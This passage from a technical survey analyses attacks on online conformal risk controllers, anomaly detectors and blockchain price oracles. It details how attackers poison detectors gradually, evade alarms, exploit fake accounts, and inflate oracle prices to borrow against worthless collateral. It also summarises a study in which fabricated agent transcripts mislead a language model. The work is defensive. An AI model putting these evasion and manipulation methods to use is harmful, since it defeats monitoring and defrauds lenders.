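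### Separate guarantees for each source

Giving each source its own controller stops both attacks through the shared threshold, because one source's rounds no longer move another's threshold. Each source's misses then stay within 21 of its own allowance at η = 0.05. Group-conditional coverage offers similar protection if the user defines each source as a group. Under either approach, a source can still save its own misses for the largest loans.

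Separate guarantees also depend on knowing who supplied the data. If each new account starts with a threshold of 0.400, an attacker can cause 14 misses in a row, abandon the account and open another. Repeating this with 100 accounts produces 1,400 misses in 1,400 rounds. The guarantee still holds for each account, because 14 misses exceed its allowance of 1.4 by 12.6, which is within the limit of 12.9.

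The service can close this gap by starting every new account's threshold at 1.045, its highest possible value. Misses then never exceed 10% of an account's rounds. However, honest newcomers get no loan in their first ten rounds, and it takes 129 hits to lower their threshold to 0.400.

Putting all newcomers in one group would shorten the wait, but an attacker can fill that group with fake accounts. With nine fake accounts for every honest one, all equally active, the attacker supplies 90% of the group's rounds. If the controller always hits in those rounds, it can miss in every honest newcomer's round and still meet its target for the group.

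### Direct attacks on controllers

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that carries out such an attack on an ACI-type controller, though one may exist elsewhere. The word "adversarial" is common in this literature, but it usually describes the data a theorem allows. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025), for example, uses it for any data sequence, including one that nobody designed to do harm.

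*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the closest direct attack, which targets a fixed threshold. In it, a language model reads the answers of other AI agents before giving its own. The attacker fabricates a transcript in which the other agents all give the same wrong answer, and can choose which questions to target. The correct answers don't change, but the prediction sets contain them less often than guaranteed.

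When the researchers recalculated the threshold on data with the same peer pressure, coverage returned to 90.0%, and the rate at which the system acted on a wrong answer fell from 12.1% to 2.6%. An online controller would probably also restore average coverage, since it keeps adjusting in response to its misses. But an attacker who applied the pressure only on selected questions could still concentrate the misses on those questions.

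Another attack alters individual inputs to make their prediction sets as large as possible. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the attacker doesn't need to know the target level or the threshold.

### How far an attacker can drag an online detector

The most relevant experiments on slow manipulation concern anomaly detectors that learn online. These detectors learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm at anything that differs too much. Unlike risk controllers, they have no feedback rule that holds their error rate at a target.

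*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies one of the simplest online anomaly detectors. The detector keeps the average of past data points and raises an alarm when a new point is further than a radius r from that average. Each point it accepts pulls the average slightly towards itself. The attacker knows everything about the detector but can only add new points, and wants to move the average far enough for the detector to accept a particular harmful request. The best strategy is to place every point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that request.

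The number of points an attacker must add depends on the detector's memory. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, i added points can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes about 6,400 points and a shift of five takes about 147,000. If the detector instead keeps a constant window of n points, i added points can move the average by i/n radii, so the same shifts take 2,000 and 5,000 points. Controllers face the same tradeoff in choosing between shrinking and fixed steps, because fixed steps help them follow real changes but also make them easier for an attacker to steer.

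These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest points keep pulling the average back, and the expected shift never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. For 5% of the data, the limit is 0.053 radii. It comes from a balance of two forces. The attacker's points push the average outwards with a strength proportional to ν, while the honest points pull it back with a strength proportional to 1 − ν times the shift so far.

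This limit fails if the detector starts to reject honest points, because rejected points no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the share of honest data that triggers an alarm exceeds a, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning. The expected shift is then at most

(ν + a(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − a))

With ν = 0.05 and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than when the detector accepts every honest point.

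Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 69 attack instances from 20 classes of exploit. With full control of the new data, the attacker needed to replace at most 35% of a 250-point window to get an exploit accepted. With partial control, the share of traffic the attacker needed to control depended on how far the exploit lay outside the boundary. These distances were small, from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. The paper's table gives the required share as 5.5% to 15.2%, but its text gives 5% to 20%.

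These shares come from the formula, but a simulated attack with one exploit agreed closely. The formula predicted a required share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. A 0.5% cap on false alarms doesn't rule out success at 16%, because the bound at that share is about 0.196 radii and the exploit needed only about 0.18. The cap limits the influence of an attacker with a small share of traffic, but does little against one with a large share.

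Only part of this carries over to risk controllers. Accepted points can move the centroid detector's boundary outwards, but an attacker can't widen a risk controller's sets with points they already cover. The attacker can, however, narrow the sets using only such points.

The false-alarm cap suggests that the service could defend against that narrowing by regularly checking its threshold on trusted data that no attacker can supply. If an attacker filled half of all rounds with hits, the miss rate on data typical of the honest users would be about 20%. On 100 trusted cases, chance usually moves a 10% rate by about three percentage points, so a rate of 20% would stand out. This defence is inferred from the detector and has not been tested. A real regime change could also trigger the check, and a service that then paused its updates would lose the long-run guarantee.

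### Slow poisoning in a water plant

Kloft and Laskov's detector was quite easy to defeat when the attacker had full control. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a more reassuring result with neural networks that monitor industrial equipment. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It raises an alarm when it reconstructs a reading badly. The operator periodically retrains it on new readings, but only those that raised no alarm.

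The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report, say, a low water level while the tank is overflowing. To prepare the detector, the attacker first feeds it slightly false readings, waits for it to retrain, and then falsifies the readings a little more. The attacker knows the network's weights and retraining schedule. Unlike the data in the attacks on the lending service, these readings are false, but the detector has no independent record to compare them with.

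Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to find suitable false readings. One moves step by step from normal readings to the intended ones. The other works backwards through training to calculate which readings would change the network most usefully.

The algorithms could hide a distortion of up to 0.4 in artificial wave signals between −1 and 1, with an alarm limit of 0.2, when the network processed the whole signal at once. Reaching 0.4 took more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. When the network processed short overlapping pieces, as industrial detectors usually do, neither algorithm could hide any significant increase at the top of the wave. Kravchik and Shabtai note that attacks at the top are usually the most valuable.

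They then tried ten sensor attacks from SWaT, a dataset from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. None got through at full size. After the researchers scaled the attacks down, four got through, at about a third to 70% of their original magnitude. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them. The fourth worked without any poisoning because its reconstruction error was already below the alarm limit, and lowering the limit stopped it.

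The retraining set was only ten times as long as the intended attack. On the artificial signals, larger training sets required more poisoned samples, so the short set probably helped the attacker, which makes the failed attacks stronger evidence of robustness. But the two search algorithms may have missed attacks that would work, and Kravchik and Shabtai tested only small autoencoders.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The web exploits lay just outside the detector's boundary, while in most of the water plant attacks the reported values were far beyond anything in the training data. The plant's sensor readings are also physically related, so a false water level has to agree with the measured flow to go undetected. A token's price has fewer such constraints, although prices on other exchanges could provide a similar check.

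### Gradual drift without an attacker

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) examines how slowly a disturbance must grow to escape detection. Simulated robots learned to move in four environments, and a separate network learned to predict each robot's next observation. Hong then added a growing error to the observations and tested whether three kinds of detector flagged the rise in prediction error. The network was not an online learner, because its weights stayed fixed after training, and Hong did not choose the disturbance in response to the detector.

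Each episode had 300 normal steps followed by up to 700 with the disturbance. When the error grew steadily by ε per step, the detection rate rose sharply from near 0% to near 100% as ε increased. For one kind of detector, this rise occurred at values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.012, depending on the environment and the detector's settings. When the error instead oscillated with amplitude ε, no detector detected it, even at ε = 0.5.

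Hong describes the detectors' failure to catch the oscillating error as the study's strongest result, but the two errors being compared differ greatly in size. After 700 steps, the steadily growing error reaches 700ε, while the oscillating one never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, the growing error reaches 7 and the oscillating one peaks at 0.01, so it is not surprising that the detectors caught only the growing error. The oscillation at ε = 0.5 is better evidence because it is as large as some of the growing errors they caught.

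Hong says the detectors miss the disturbances because positive and negative ones cancel over each cycle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors monitor squared prediction errors, which are never negative.

Hopper, a fragile one-legged robot, often fell before any detector reacted. At ε = 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Even with almost no disturbance, it fell in about half of its episodes, so the disturbance accounts for only some of the falls.

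A slow attack would work differently on a risk controller because the controller has no alarm to evade. An attacker who shifts the data slowly cannot cause more misses than the long-run guarantee allows, though the slow pace may help against a separate drift alarm.

### Certified limits on adaptive poisoning

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the damage from every possible attack of a certain kind, whereas experiments can test only the attacks that researchers think of. Earlier limits of this type, called certificates, covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training, or who plant a hidden trigger. The paper's certificate covers attackers who watch the algorithm learn and adapt their attacks in response.

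Their framework covers algorithms that update their parameters θ after every data point. With a fixed probability in each step, the attacker chooses the point from a permitted set. Otherwise it comes from an honest source whose behaviour doesn't change. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the largest value of

gain(θ) + expected λ after the update − λ(θ)

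over all parameters and all permitted choices of the attacker.

The reason resembles the proof of the long-run guarantee. Once the system has settled into a steady pattern, the average change in λ is zero, so adding that change to the gain leaves the average gain the same. The average gain therefore can't exceed the largest value of this sum. The hard part is finding a λ that makes this largest value small.

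For the basic controller, suppose the attacker chooses the data in a share ν of rounds and the gain is everyone else's chance of a miss at the current threshold q. A suitable choice is λ(q) = −q/(η(1 − ν)), which makes the expression equal α/(1 − ν) when the attacker's data would produce a hit and (α − ν)/(1 − ν) when they would produce a miss. The first value is larger, so under these assumptions no adaptive strategy can raise everyone else's long-run miss rate above what an attacker achieves by always causing hits. This calculation applies the theorem and is not a result from the paper.

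Bose and colleagues work out certificates for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers. They also use the certificates to choose an algorithm's settings by minimising its loss on honest data plus a multiple of the certified worst case. They leave more complex algorithms to future work.

The certificate depends on the assumption that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Bose and colleagues justify this assumption by imagining a large population of users, a small fraction of whom are hostile. Fake accounts undermine that justification, because one hostile person can keep increasing their share of the data for as long as they can create more accounts.

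### Poisoning before the controller starts

Research on poisoning conformal prediction began with the batch version, which calculates its threshold once. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* as the first work on the subject. Their attacker adds a limited number of manipulated examples to the training data to change how uncertain the model appears about chosen cases. The attacker does not know the model's parameters or the rest of the training data.

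The attack is designed to stay hidden by keeping the predicted labels correct and the true labels inside the prediction sets, changing only the size of the sets. A doctor who treats small sets as a sign of confidence could trust a prediction too much, or waste time on a clear case. Li and colleagues report that this attack manipulated uncertainty more effectively than ordinary poisoning, which is meant to cause wrong predictions, and that existing defences didn't stop it.

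An online controller would probably not stop this attack either, because the controller reacts only to hits and misses, and the attack is designed to leave coverage unchanged.

Other researchers have developed ways to protect the data that set the threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) assumes that an attacker can alter the inputs of at most k calibration cases by a limited amount, and calculates the most harmful change in the threshold that could result. In a simple version, the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores. Altering five scores can shift the ranking by at most five places, so the 95th smallest score after the alteration is always at least as cautious as the original threshold.

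*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) limits the number of altered examples in both the training and the calibration data, and sets requirements for both the coverage and the size of the prediction sets. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites a method that Yang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2026. The method combines several predictors to guarantee robustness against poisoning.

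All these defences protect a finished dataset with a limited number of altered examples. In a continuous stream, if an attacker supplies a constant share of the data, the total number of altered examples keeps growing, so a safety margin for five bad scores soon becomes too small.

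## Combining several sources when some are manipulated

A limit on the number of bad sources in each round still works as the stream grows, unlike a fixed allowance for bad data points. A service that gets the same price from several sources can use such a limit. Blockchain lending is a demanding test because anyone who distorts a price there can profit within minutes.

### How a false price becomes money

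A price oracle supplies market prices to programs on a blockchain, such as the lending service in the price example. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a paper on the design of price benchmarks, explains that blockchain lenders always require collateral because no court will enforce repayment. If the oracle overvalues the collateral, a borrower can take out a loan larger than the collateral's actual value and never repay it.

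Many oracles take their prices from exchanges where people trade against a pool of two currencies. The ratio of the two amounts sets the price, and under a common rule their product stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so a token costs $1,000. A trader who pays in another $1,000,000 receives 500 tokens. The pool then holds 500 tokens and $2,000,000, so the price is $4,000. In a pool a thousand times smaller, $1,000 has the same effect. *Following Devils' Footprint* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a flaw in the victim's own program from indirect attacks, which distort a pool in order to change the price the victim uses.

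Attackers can pay for large purchases with a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes four stages of an attack: raise the money, distort the pool's price, get the oracle to pass on that price, and borrow against it. Attackers can also take an oracle's reporting machines offline or delay their data.

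Two attacks in 2026 exploited inflated token prices at very different cost. Protos' *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* describes an attacker who spent $7 million driving up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and borrowed almost $9 million against it from the lending service Moonwell. The attacker lost an estimated $3.8 million selling the tokens afterwards, leaving a profit of about $5 million. The September attack on the lending service Nostra cost far less. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), the oracle valued Nostra's token at about 8,306 times its real price, and one account borrowed $3.5 million against collateral worth roughly $421. The oracle had blended a clean quote with a false one, which apparently came from a small pool the attacker had set up.

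Better price feeds can't stop every theft of this kind. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study in which flaws in the programs' own logic account for 55% of flash-loan losses. A program can also misuse a correct number, as in February, when a Moonwell contract valued a token worth 1.12 ether (around $2,200) at $1.12.

### What a median fixes

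An attacker who controls one of several quotes can move their average by any amount by making that quote large enough. If one of three quotes is false, the median still stays within the range of the two honest ones. *From Means to Medians* finds that blockchain finance mostly uses the median, while the mean is more common in traditional finance. With only two quotes, as in the Nostra blend, the median equals the average and gives no protection against a false quote.

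The median also works over time. *Ormer* (2024) proposes a running median of a market's recent prices, which needs a fixed amount of storage however many prices arrive. If 11 of the last 30 one-minute prices are false, the median still lies within the range of the honest ones. But a real crash takes about 15 minutes to show up in the median. The step size in a controller creates the same conflict between speed and stability. Ormer adds a correction to reduce the delay.

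A median doesn't show how far apart the sources are. Suppose two honest sources report $1,000 and $1,300 in a disorderly market and a manipulated one reports $1,700. A lender who sees only the median, $1,300, can't tell that the sources differ by hundreds of dollars.

### How ACon² builds a consensus set

ACon², a 2022 method by Park and colleagues, takes data from K sources and outputs a set of prices instead of a single price.

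1. Run a separate adaptive controller for each source k, with its own target level α_k. The controller puts an interval around its forecast of that source's next price.
2. Choose β, the largest number of sources that an attacker is assumed to manipulate in one round.
3. For every possible price, count the intervals that contain it.
4. Keep the prices that lie in at least K − β intervals. These form the consensus set.
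5. When the new prices arrive, update each controller with the price from its own source.

The vote requires at least K − β intervals to contain a price because at least that many sources are honest in every round. A price inside all the honest intervals therefore stays in the set, whatever the manipulated sources report.

With three sources and β = 1, a price needs two votes. Honest source A's interval is $975 to $1,025 and honest source B's is $990 to $1,040, so they overlap from $990 to $1,025. The table shows what an attacker who controls source C can do.

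| Interval of source C | Consensus set |
|---|---|
| $1,650 to $1,750 | $990 to $1,025 |
| $1,020 to $1,070 | $990 to $1,040 |
| $940 to $995 | $975 to $1,025 |
| Every price | $975 to $1,040 |

The extreme lie in the first row has no effect. The subtler ones widen the set, but never beyond the range covered by the two honest intervals. C also cannot remove the overlap between A and B from the set, so a service that lends against the set's lower end never values the token above $990. The attacker can still push the lower end down to $975, which could force some borrowers to sell their collateral.

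The case in the last row is easy to bring about. If C's prices jump around enough, its interval keeps missing, and the controller widens it until it contains every possible value.

This protection depends on the honest intervals overlapping. Suppose A's interval is $975 to $1,000 and B's is $1,010 to $1,040, so the attacker has the deciding vote. If the attacker's interval matches B's, the combined set is $1,010 to $1,040. If it matches A's, the set is $975 to $1,000, and if it overlaps neither, the set is empty.

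### The guarantee

Park and colleagues prove that the error levels of the sources add up. The long-run miss rate of the consensus set is at most

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K

apart from the error with which each controller meets its own target. The result assumes that the attacker manipulates at most β sources in a round and that an honest source's price behaves like the true price. Each controller also has to hold its own miss rate near α_k.

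If every honest interval contains the true price, that price has at least K − β votes and is in the consensus set. So whenever the consensus set misses the true price, at least one honest interval has missed it too. The number of consensus misses therefore can't exceed the controllers' total number of misses.

For an overall miss rate target of 10% with three sources, the user can give each source a target of 3.3%. If each controller uses the basic update with η = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, it has at most 21 more misses than its target allows, so the consensus set has at most 63 more than the 10% target allows. That puts the miss rate at most 6.3 percentage points above the target over 1,000 rounds, and 0.6 points above it over 10,000. This bound holds for any data, even if the attacker switches sources every round, provided the honest sources report exactly the true price.

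Because of the sum, adding sources makes each source's interval wider. With seven sources, each gets a target of about 1.4%. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the individual intervals are then 49% wider than at a 10% target, compared with 29% wider for three sources.

Research on voting without attackers suggests a way to reduce this drawback. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their 2024 book that if K sets each miss the truth with probability at most α, the set of values contained in more than half of them misses it with probability at most 2α. This bound doesn't grow with K because the majority set misses only when at least half of the K sets miss at the same time. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) develops this idea for sets that depend on each other in unknown ways.

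The same reasoning applies to the choice of β. Suppose there are 21 sources, the same five are always manipulated, and each of the others has a miss rate of α. Setting β = 5 requires 16 votes, so a single honest miss can exclude the true price, and the bound is 16α. Setting β = 10 requires only 11 votes. At least six of the 16 honest intervals then have to miss together to exclude the true price, which can happen in at most 16α/6, or about 2.7α, of rounds. The five attackers still need the support of six honest sources to get a false price into the set. Lowering the threshold makes the set larger, but β should still be just under half the number of sources, rather than the user's best guess at the number of attackers. If β were half or more, the β attackers that the user allows for could put a false price into the set on their own.

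### What the experiments measured

Park and colleagues tested ACon² on two price datasets and in a case study on Ethereum. One dataset follows the price of ether in dollars. The other follows INV, the token of the lending service Inverse Finance, through a real manipulation in 2022. Park and colleagues also wrote the algorithm in Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts. The version of *ACon²* published at the USENIX Security conference presents this implementation as evidence that the method could be practical on a blockchain.

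During the INV manipulation, the consensus set was first empty and then ran from 5.03 to 5.11, a range that contained none of the three reported prices. This can happen because the overlap of two intervals need not include the centre of either. For example, intervals of 3 to 5.1 and 5 to 7 overlap only between 5 and 5.1. The method detected a problem, which a median wouldn't have done, but a lender could hardly have used that range as the price of INV.

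A more basic problem with the coverage figures is that they measure how often a set contained the median of the sources, because nobody knows a token's true price. If an attacker moves two of three sources, the median moves too, and a set that follows it still counts as correct. The figures also can't show that ACon² is more accurate than a median, because the median has no error by definition.

These results are from 2022 and cover few sources and one real attack. A limited search found no later paper that directly extends or criticises the method, so nobody appears to have tested it against an attacker who adapts to its intervals.

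### More bad sources than the limit allows

If two of three sources report a false price of about $1,700, the consensus set settles around $1,700 and misses the true price in every round. The guarantee gives no partial protection in those rounds.

The overall effect on coverage depends on how often more sources are manipulated than the user allowed for. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), which combines reports from many computers to find sets of correct answers, proves that coverage falls by at most the probability that more computers fail than the user declared. That theorem assumes exchangeable data, but the counting argument behind ACon² gives the same kind of result online, since the user can treat every round in which the limit was exceeded as a miss. If each of three sources is manipulated in 5% of rounds, independently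 of the others, two or more are manipulated in about 0.7% of rounds.

Assuming that the sources are independent is optimistic, though. Three oracles that read the same pool amount to one source, and a single purchase distorts them all. Traders link even separate exchanges by buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. An attacker who spends millions on a token, as in the Moonwell case, can raise its price everywhere. Every source then reports a price at which people are trading, so no vote among the sources can reveal the attack.

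Another approach is to remove bad sources. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) summarises the calibration scores that each participant submits and looks for participants whose summaries stand out. In one of its experiments, 40% of participants were malicious. The method sets a threshold from a batch of scores, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to a changing stream. In a live market, an honest exchange that reacts first to news would also stand out.

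A source that sends no data also counts toward the limit. Suppose an attacker takes source A offline and gives C an interval of $1,035 to $1,100, while B honestly reports $990 to $1,040. A value still needs two votes, so the set shrinks to $1,035 to $1,040. The attack has raised the lower end by $45.

Some oracle designs tolerate a smaller share of dishonest machines because the machines must first agree on what each of them reported. The protocol in *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) works only if fewer than a third of the machines are dishonest. ACon² can leave this agreement to the blockchain, which gives every machine the same record of the reports.

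### Honest sources in a crash

Honest sources often fail at the same moment. In a crash, every exchange's price leaves its interval at once, and the consensus set misses too. The guarantee still holds, because if three controllers with targets of 3.3% always miss together, the consensus set misses in only 3.3% of rounds, well below the 10% allowed. But those misses all fall in the crash, when the lender most needs a correct price.

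The stricter individual targets also slow the return to normal. With η = 0.05, each threshold takes 300 hits to fall by 0.5, compared with 100 at a 10% target.

Prices on different exchanges can also drift apart in a crash, because the traders who normally keep them in line can't keep up. This disagreement lets a single manipulated source determine the combined price. Protos reports that a price discrepancy during the market crash of 10 October 2025 led to $12 million in forced sales at Moonwell and left $1.7 million of unpaid debt.

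### When no source reports the true price

Honest sources normally differ slightly. *Delphi* (2024), which presents a protocol that lets oracle machines settle on approximately the same value, collected Bitcoin prices from ten exchanges every minute for two weeks to measure how much honest reports differ. If the lender wants a price for the whole market, each exchange's price is slightly wrong even when nobody is cheating.

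If the user can bound these differences, widening each interval by that bound on both sides restores the guarantee. For example, if every honest source is always within $5 of the true price, an interval that contains the source's price will also contain the true price once it is widened by $5 on both sides. Without such a bound, the guarantee covers only what honest sources report. If they all quote an outdated price, the set can miss the true price in every round while every controller records hits.

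### When the consensus set is empty

An empty set always counts as a miss, so when the theorem's assumptions hold, its bound on the miss rate also applies to empty sets. An attacker within the limit can't cause an empty set while the honest intervals overlap.

Park and colleagues' algorithm leaves the lender to decide what to do when the set is empty. Refusing new loans is safe, but halting forced sales of collateral is not, because a falling price can leave existing loans without enough collateral. Using the last non-empty set keeps the service running but relies on an old price while the sources disagree, and an attacker may have caused that disagreement by moving one source's price away when two honest sources already differed.

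## Sources that change their behaviour in response to the controller

A dealer who sells tokens to the lending service can see the interval before quoting a price, and a wider interval lets the dealer ask for a higher one. This raises two separate questions: whether the average error on the data that occurred met its target, and whether a different controller would have led to better data.

The long-run guarantee answers only the first, because it doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened under another controller.

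### A model of sources that exploit caution

Suppose dealers normally quote $30 from the forecast, and add b dollars for every dollar that the interval extends beyond the forecast. A score of 1 stands for $100 or more, so the threshold needed to cover a quote is

0.3 + bq

where q is the threshold in use. The controller settles where the two are equal, at q = 0.3/(1 − b), unless that exceeds the maximum score of 1.

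| Reaction b | Solution of the formula | Interval around a $1,000 forecast | Long-run miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | about $970 to $1,030 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | about $940 to $1,060 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | every price, in nine rounds out of ten | 10% |

In the last row, every threshold below 1 leads to a miss, because the dealers always quote beyond it. The threshold rises to 1 and stays near it, with nine full sets for each miss. Coverage is 90% in all three cases, but the service can lend about $970 against a token in the first case, about $940 in the second and usually nothing in the third. Most sets are full once b reaches 0.7, so dealers can make the controller useless without matching every extra dollar of caution.

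### Comparing with what would have happened

In this model, no lower fixed threshold would have covered the quotes. A different reaction can leave the controller stuck at a needlessly high threshold. Suppose dealers quote $30 from the forecast while the interval extends less than $50 from it, and $80 from the forecast once the interval extends further. A controller that starts at 0.4 settles near 0.3, and one that starts at 0.6 settles near 0.8. Five misses in a row during a brief crisis lift the threshold from 0.3 to 0.525, and the dealers' $80 quotes then keep it near 0.8 after the crisis ends. The problem isn't visible in the record of quotes, because a threshold of 0.3 would have missed every quote made since.

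Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that allows for such reactions, called policy regret. Write f_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the loss in round t, which may depend on all actions so far. Policy regret is the expected value of

Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The second sum is the loss the player would have incurred by repeating one action y from the start, with the adversary reacting to those repeated actions. Ordinary regret instead uses f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y), which assumes that the adversary reacts to the player's actual past actions even though the player is playing y. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

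An algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action after which the adversary assigns every option the same loss, then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing, although its total loss keeps growing.

If dealers react only to the current interval, ordinary regret still makes sense, provided that the loss for each alternative threshold is calculated from the quotes that threshold would have attracted. The regret guarantees for conformal controllers use the recorded scores for every threshold instead.

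No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the adversary looks only at the player's first action. If that action is y, the player loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise loses nothing. A player who chooses y with probability p loses about pT on average over T rounds, while playing any other action throughout would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because the player's later actions don't affect the losses.

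The prospects are better if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The player can then hold each action for τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learn from the average loss over that block. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary has forgotten the earlier actions, so the remaining losses show how it responds to the current one. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(T), the new one has policy regret of at most

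τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

If R(T) = √T, the bound on policy regret over a million rounds, with blocks of 100 and a memory of ten rounds, is about 110,000, or 0.11 per round. The original algorithm's bound on ordinary regret is 0.001 per round.

The basic threshold update can't benefit from this directly, because it doesn't deliberately try different thresholds. When the threshold is near 0.8, each small decrease leads to a miss that sends it back up. Updating only after each block of 100 rounds would also raise the limit on excess misses from 21 to 2,100 at η = 0.05.

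### Preparing for the reaction in advance

If the user can predict how people will react, they can set the threshold to allow for it from the start. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, study people who alter their features, the information a model uses, but can't change the outcome. For example, a student at risk of dropping out might try to look safer so that the prediction set no longer includes "dropout". The dealer doesn't fit this model, because the dealer's quote is the outcome.

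The method works on one batch of calibration data:

1. List the alterations that people might make, including no alteration.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score of the true outcome under every alteration and keep the largest.
3. Set the threshold from these largest scores as in split conformal prediction.

Suppose a model gives a student a 70% chance of dropping out, but the student could lower this to 20% by altering the features. The student later drops out. If the score is 1 minus the probability given to the true outcome, the student's score is counted as 0.8 instead of 0.3. If old and new cases are exchangeable, the resulting prediction set has at least a 90% probability of containing the true outcome under all the listed alterations at once.

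The user can build the list of alterations from a model in which people weigh an alteration's benefits against its drawbacks, or from a simulator that repeatedly tries small changes and keeps the best. The alterations may depend on the score function but not on the threshold. If people react to the threshold, the user has to list their responses to every possible threshold.

If the real reaction isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest listed reaction. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. But if alterations are deterministic and the list is slightly wrong for everyone, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise including randomness in the listed alterations.

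The method was tested on three main datasets. The table shows results for an ordinary prediction model when people weigh benefits against costs. Coverage here means the set contained the true value under every alteration considered.

| Dataset | Standard coverage | Strategic coverage | Increase in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Spam email | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
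| Online shopping | 44% | 89% | 0.14 |

An increase of 1.06 labels in set size is large when the only labels are "spam" and "not spam", though Csillag and colleagues call the increases small. A model trained to withstand alterations reduced the increase for spam to 0.38.

These tests used only simulated reactions, and those in the table matched the list. When simulated people tried harder than the list allowed for, coverage usually fell below its target, unless the list already included a high level of effort. An online controller needs no such list, but it adjusts to a reaction only after misses, while this method also protects the first case.

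### Recalibrating until the reaction settles

The user can also observe the reaction and recalibrate. Suppose the lending service starts with a threshold of 0, collects a batch of quotes, resets the threshold to the value those quotes required, and repeats. With b = 0.5, the first four recalibrations give thresholds of 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, and the sequence approaches 0.6. With b = 0.8, the fifth recalibration takes the threshold past 1.

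In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) apply this idea to robots that move among other agents. A robot predicts where the others will go and keeps a margin around those predictions. When it widens the margin, the others see it move differently and change their own paths, so the prediction errors used to set the margin are out of date. The method records a batch of interactions, computes a new margin for each prediction horizon, runs the robot with them and records another batch.

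The process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the margin changes when the agents' behaviour shifts, and the second is how much their behaviour shifts when the margin changes. After ten repetitions, about 0.1% of the initial distance from the final state remains if the product is 0.5, and about 35% remains if it is 0.9. The second sensitivity can be very large when behaviour switches abruptly. Binny and Dixit argue that it is bounded if the planner's problem is well behaved and its constraints vary smoothly, but a pedestrian who suddenly passes on the other side of the robot might break that condition.

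In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. The guarantee from each batch covers only interactions like those in that batch. It covers the robot's new behaviour once the process has settled, but not necessarily before.

With b = 0.5, a service that deploys a threshold of 0.3 needs 0.45 to cover the dealers' quotes, so it misses every quote in that batch. It keeps missing quotes as its threshold rises towards 0.6. If the service instead starts with full sets, its next thresholds are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and each one covers the quotes that dealers send in response.

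### Reducing caution in safe steps

Starting a controller at a safe setting isn't enough when relaxing that setting makes the data worse. For example, a bank that approves more loans automatically may encourage applicants to present themselves as safer than they are. Such effects are called "performative", meaning that a prediction or decision changes the data it is about. The method in *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts at a setting with no loss and allows for this effect before each step.

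As with the threshold, a larger setting λ is more cautious. After each batch, the method moves to the lowest λ at which this condition and all more cautious ones hold:

measured loss at λ + c + τ(λ_current − λ) ≤ α

The measured loss is the loss λ would have produced on the current batch. The term c allows for chance variation, and the last term allows for the source's reaction to changes in λ. This last allowance is valid if τ is at least γ, the maximum shift in the loss distribution per unit change in λ.

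Suppose the bank is at λ = 1, with a risk limit of 0.3, c = 0.03 and τ = 1. At λ = 0.8, the measured loss is 0.05, so the total is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.28. This is below the limit, so the bank can move there. It then collects a new batch of data, and the allowance for the reaction resets to zero because the new data already contain the reaction to λ = 0.8. The process stops when the next step would be too small.

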